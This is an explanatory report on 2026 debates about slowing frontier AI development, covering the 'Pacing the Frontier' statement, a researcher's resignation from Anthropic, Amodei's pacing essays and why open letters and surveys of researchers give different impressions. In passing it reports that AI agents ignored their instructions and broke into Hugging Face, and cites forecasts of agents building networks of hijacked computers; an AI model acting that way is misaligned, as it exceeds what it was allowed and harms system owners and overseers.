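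OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some testing that summer without waiting for the other's agreement, so a company can evidently pause briefly on its own to fix a specific problem. The claim that no company can slow alone is therefore too strong if it covers every kind of slowing. It is more convincing for a slowdown that lasts months or years, which would give competitors time to overtake.

### From wanting the option to wanting a slowdown now

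Seventy signatories, about 6% of the total, had added a public comment by the end of the first day. Only about six of them clearly asked for a slowdown now or soon, though the count depends on how one reads remarks such as Will Yager's, that the world "should take the time to do this right". People who comment may feel more strongly than those who only sign.

Some commenters were wary of slowing AI at all. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but thought automated research could make it so within a couple of years. Dawn Song, who leads AI research teams at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme" and thought the world might never need it. She wanted experts to design and test the tools in advance because nobody could safely invent them in a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google signed for a similar reason, but warned that a careless attempt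 could do more harm than good. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors continued.

Others were much more alarmed. David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, feared every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought that an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development, might soon become urgent. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down", a view that Song and Sawyer don't share.

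Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to put more of their abilities into safety research without doing less research overall. None of the five answers to the AI Impacts question about pace fits this view. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that many proposals for a slowdown or pause would concentrate control of AI among a few. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced work into private systems, where few people could examine it.

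### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed "Pacing the Frontier", resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of data, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune reported that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

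Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they are under, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, but he did not claim it was fake. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *'Gambling with our lives'*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it and continued anyway. According to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company.

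In an interview covered by Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected growing pressure to make companies skip steps in overseeing their models. He wanted more coordination between companies and suggested that even a temporary pause in improving models' capabilities might be necessary. That goes beyond the text he had signed six weeks earlier, although he may already have held this view.

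Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. One, Evan Hubinger, leads alignment science there and had also signed the July statement. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In 2024, about half of AI Impacts' respondents also gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance, but AI Impacts had not limited its questions to the next ten years.

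Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but made opposite decisions about working at Anthropic. Stanciuc thinks their decisions depended on whether they accepted the argument that a less careful competitor would take the lead if Anthropic stopped.

Support also came from outside the company. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who wrote an influential paper with Amodei in 2016, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

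### Amodei's call to slow down

In July, Amodei and the other signatories had asked only for the means to slow AI progress. Later in September, he asked for slower progress, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

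He said he changed his mind because AI had started to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face intrusion had shown what agents might do when they ignore their instructions. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought more capable agents could, within six to 12 months, build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

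Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

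Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Outside evaluators could tell competitors and governments whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but any slowing would have to come from the other two steps, which Anthropic can't carry out alone.

Amodei hoped to delay critical levels of AI capability by a year or two, but he did not want companies to stop training models. If AI would otherwise reach those levels in two years, a one-year delay would mean working at two-thirds of the current speed, and a two-year delay would mean working at half. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety research, which weakens Nora Belrose's objection that a pause would leave researchers without suitable systems to study.

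Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. That would slow releases while development continued, and outsiders would know less about the most capable systems.

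Governments were less receptive at first. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei had tried to address this concern by insisting that China must not overtake the United States during a slowdown. He also supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, though these may make it harder to reach an agreement with China.

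Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily to follow them. He argued that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build and govern it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's commercial success can lead competitors to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic also leads them to race towards superintelligence, which is not worth it if even the best company's practices are inadequate.

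### Whether the leading companies would gain

Critics suspected commercial motives, as they had with the 2023 letters. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public when Amodei's essay appeared. Alberto mentions the theory that the essay was a marketing ploy for Anthropic's share sale, though he takes Amodei's worries at face value. Alberto also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of wanting to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly.

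Some facts fit the charge. About 76% of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. Amodei also wants action against unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Such action would protect Anthropic's business as well as the American lead.

Whether a slowdown favours the leaders depends on its form. If every developer had to spend $100 million a year on safety checks, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend all of its revenue. A limit on capabilities would have the opposite effect, because the leader would reach it first and have to wait while others caught up, so a six-month lead would disappear after six months.

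The companies' leaders deny that they want to shut out competitors. Altman said that a slowdown must not feel like collusion or regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage. Amodei complained that critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation, and wrote in November that the company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but says it doesn't always do so.

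These assurances come from people with a great deal of money at stake, and people with less to gain provide better evidence. Staff at Meta and Thinking Machines also signed the July statement, although a slowdown that protected the leading companies would hurt their own. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed despite being "firmly opposed to regulatory capture". Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

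## Why letters and surveys give different impressions

"Pacing the Frontier" was signed by 1,134 employees of AI companies on its first day, and the Future of Life Institute's two letters have together drawn more than 165,000 signatures. Yet neither of AI Impacts' surveys on pace found a majority for slower progress. These results are compatible because a signature count doesn't show what share of the field agrees, and because the letters and surveys differed in what people were asked, who was reached and when.

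### Counting supporters without counting everyone else

A letter lists only the people who agree with it, while a survey also counts those who disagree and can therefore report the share of respondents who hold each view. Even a long list of signatures may represent a small minority if the field is large.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to its December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, and 34% of those who answered the pace question wanted slower progress. If the same were true of everyone invited, about 6,800 people would want slower progress. That is six times as many as signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, but still only about a third of those invited. Even the 9% who chose "much slower" would amount to about 1,800 people. An equal share to those who wanted slower progress wanted it faster, so a rival letter in favour of acceleration could attract as many signatures.

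This calculation assumes that the nine in ten people who didn't reply think like those who did. There would be about 8,700 supporters of slower progress if they were only two-thirds as likely to reply as everyone else, and about 5,100 if everyone else was two-thirds as likely to reply as they were. AI Impacts also invited some people by mistake, and almost a quarter of the replies came from them. If the same share of all invitations were mistakes, the estimate would fall from 6,800 to about 5,200.

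Even if nobody who ignored the AI Impacts survey invitation wanted slower progress, about 540 respondents did, which is 34% of the 1,580 whose answers AI Impacts analysed. They could have formed a longer list of signatories than the extinction statement of May 2023 had on its first day.

A little evidence suggests that some opponents of slowing chose not to take the survey. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined it a link for explaining why, and 12 used it. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, and one consequence mentioned was advocacy for slowing AI progress. Katja Grace thinks it unlikely that as many as a tenth of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. If a tenth did, and all of them opposed slowing, support for slowing would fall from 34% to about 31%.

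Grace also thinks AI safety researchers were probably more likely to reply than others, which would again inflate support for slowing. But in 2023 only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them wanted slower progress and they replied at twice the normal rate, the true share of researchers who wanted it would have been about 31% instead of 35%.

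People who sign a letter select themselves much more strongly than people who answer a survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before an event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question about extinction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. Self-selection probably explains much of this gap, but the audience also came from a different population and answered a slightly different question more than two years later.

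A missing signature is also hard to interpret. Someone who agrees with a letter may never see it, or may not sign because she worries about her employer's reaction. Almost a quarter of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, so some of their colleagues probably did have this worry.

Signature totals also tend only to rise, unlike the share of support in a survey, because people who change their minds rarely ask to have their names removed. The count for the 2025 superintelligence statement went from about 2,000 to more than 134,000, but this doesn't show that support grew.

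### What a signatory agrees to

The letters and survey questions concern different kinds of work, and most of them have different conditions for ending any restraint.

| Text or question | What would slow or stop | For whom | How long, or until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Nothing | Nobody | No period |
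| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Nothing yet, but governments would prepare tools to pace automated AI development | Possibly all frontier developers later | No period |
| AI Impacts, 2023 and 2024 | All AI progress | All projects equally | Five years |
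| AAAI, 2025 | Research aimed at AGI | Everyone | Until people can fully control AGI |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | AI development, if it now goes as fast as possible | Nobody in particular | No period |
| Cybernews, 2026 | Frontier AI | Frontier developers | Temporary, for those who chose a pause |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Development of a model with dangerous capabilities | The company that finds them | No stated end |
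| Field, 2025 | The building of AGI | Everyone | No date, only "never", "not soon" or "soon" |

A signatory of the 2023 pause letter would most naturally tell AI Impacts that she wants "somewhat slower" progress. But she could also reasonably answer "current speed", because even if the whole field stopped for six months and then returned to its old speed, it would lose only 10% of five years' progress, and the letter's pause would have covered only the largest models. She could also oppose the halt in AAAI's question, which would last until AGI can be fully controlled and so may go on much longer than six months.

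Signing the extinction statement is compatible with any survey answer about the pace of AI progress, since the statement doesn't call for a slowdown. A signatory of the superintelligence statement could choose "somewhat faster" if she mainly wants better tools for medicine and science. She would find it harder to oppose the halt to AGI research described in AAAI's survey if she thinks such research leads directly to superintelligence.

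Signing "Pacing the Frontier" is compatible with preferring the "current speed" of AI progress, as signatories' public comments on the letter show. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he didn't consider the current pace dangerous. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, wrote that good outcomes from AI were most likely, but that the risk of catastrophe justified building safety mechanisms in advance. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI went a little further and thought some capabilities might already justify pacing, though he hoped the tools would not be excessive.

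Some signatories might give AI Impacts a more restrictive answer than they would give their own government. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." AI Impacts avoided that problem by asking about an equal change in speed across all projects, so its question should attract more support for slowing than a letter asking one country to slow down alone.

People who want slower progress may also refuse to sign these letters, or be unable to. Marta, the invented researcher who wants progress to be "somewhat slower", rejects both a six-month pause and a halt. She likes the idea behind "Pacing the Frontier", but she works at a university, so she can't sign it. A survey would count her as a supporter of slowing even though she hasn't signed any of the letters.

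What a letter asks for also affects which prominent people sign it. Yann LeCun agreed to the Asilomar Principles, a 2017 list of general principles for AI, but argued against the pause in 2023. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the signatories of such texts have varied with the ideas in them.

Polls of the American public have a similar problem. In mid-September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 adults about AI for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% thought AI development should pause to reduce the risks, 31% thought it should continue and 22% didn't know. About two weeks later, 64% of 2,140 adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Interfax reported this as *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* ("Most Americans favour slowing the development of AI"), which goes slightly further than what respondents had said.

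Most of the 16-point gap between the AP-NORC and Politico polls could come from how the pollsters handled undecided people, rather than from wording. Only 1% gave no answer in the AP-NORC poll, and 61% of those who took a side in Politico's poll wanted a pause. A letter's list of signatures leaves out undecided people entirely.

### Who could answer and who could sign

AI Impacts' 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies because, as Portfolio explains, these companies publish less and less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts draws its sample. AAAI's sample has a similar weakness, since about two-thirds of its respondents worked mainly at universities. "Pacing the Frontier" has the opposite weakness, because only people at frontier companies could sign.

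Including the missing company researchers could change AI Impacts' result, but probably wouldn't produce a majority for slower progress. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 26,000 people in total, according to LinkedIn. If a quarter of them do research and none are already on AI Impacts' list, those researchers would make up about 25% of the enlarged group. Support for slower progress would then reach half only if nearly all of the added researchers wanted it. If 60% did, total support would rise from 34% to about 40%.

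Nobody has asked a random sample of frontier company staff about pace, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. Only about six of the 70 people who commented on "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day clearly wanted a slowdown now or soon.

Video interviews with company staff are another source of evidence, and they involve even more selection. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. But SMARTmania, a Czech technology site, reports that Palisade found people through its own contacts and that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say. Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams were over-represented. The interviews help explain why some insiders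 are worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many are.

Anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's letters, and the general public is more worried about AI than researchers are. In the AP-NORC poll, only 8% of American adults wanted faster development, compared with 34% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2024. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited in Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. An open letter may therefore collect signatures easily even if most researchers disagree with it.

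### Surveys from before the events of 2026

Timing can explain little of the difference between letters and surveys in 2023, when AI Impacts ran its survey only seven months after the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter. It could explain much more in 2026. As of 24 November 2026, the latest survey AI Impacts listed was from December 2024, 19 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and company staff published "Pacing the Frontier".

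Newer studies don't fill this gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds and can reconsider their views. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, and they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world continued as usual. However, a catastrophe could mean $100 billion in losses, which is far less severe than extinction, and the study's summary reports no question about the pace of AI progress.

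Cybernews asked about pace in October 2026, but only 103 researchers took part. Their answers suggest that the main worry behind "Pacing the Frontier" extends beyond company staff. According to Playtech, 30.4% considered it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good.

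Support for slower progress would have to rise 16 points from its December 2024 level to reach a majority. It changed by less than one point in the previous 14 months, even though researchers' forecasts for machines that outdo people at every task moved five years closer. This is a reason to doubt that faster progress alone would produce such a rise. But a real break-in by AI agents and public warnings from colleagues may persuade researchers who were unmoved by new benchmark results. A majority of published researchers may favor slowing in late 2026, but this remains unproven until someone repeats the AI Impacts question.

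### The claim that AI researchers want a pause

News reports often present a letter from some experts as a demand from the profession, or misstate what the letter asked for. The 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition, but Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* used "pause" in the headline, "halt" in the summary and "slowdown" in the text. Its "AI leaders" were among a group of more than 850 public figures. Notebookcheck ran the headline "OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down", though according to the article they wanted tools for slowing AI if necessary.

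ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* was more precise about the 2023 letter because it gave the length of the pause and didn't attribute the request to researchers in general.

Reports on surveys can exaggerate too. Playtech's headline on the Cybernews survey put support for slowing AI at almost 40%, while Sandle included supporters of a pause and reported more than half. Sandle also presented the survey as a sign that unease about pace was "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", although 35% of AI Impacts' respondents already wanted slower progress in October 2023.

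No survey of the wider field has found a majority for a pause. The best evidence for one comes from a survey by Schuett and colleagues of 51 specialists in AGI safety and governance, who overwhelmingly agreed that a company should pause after finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But this was a specialist group, and the pause they supported might never begin. It is fair to say that many AI researchers want slower progress, but a claim that they want a pause needs to specify which researchers and what kind of pause.

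### The claim that most AI researchers oppose slowing down

AAAI found that 70% of respondents opposed a proposal to stop AGI research until people could fully control AGI. Many of them might still accept a modest slowdown.

AI Impacts' results don't clearly support the claim, although 65% of respondents in 2023 didn't choose slower progress. In the same survey, 62% didn't choose faster progress, and in December 2024 both figures were 66%. These totals include people who preferred the current speed, and AI Impacts didn't ask whether they would object to going a little slower. Only the respondents who wanted faster progress, 34% in December 2024, clearly preferred the opposite of a slowdown.

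In its article on the 2023 survey, The Decoder pointed out that three times as many respondents chose "much faster" as "much slower". That ratio had probably fallen by December 2024, when the share choosing "much slower" had risen to 9%. To keep the same ratio, about 29% would have had to choose "much faster", leaving only 5% for "somewhat faster", which 23% chose in 2023.
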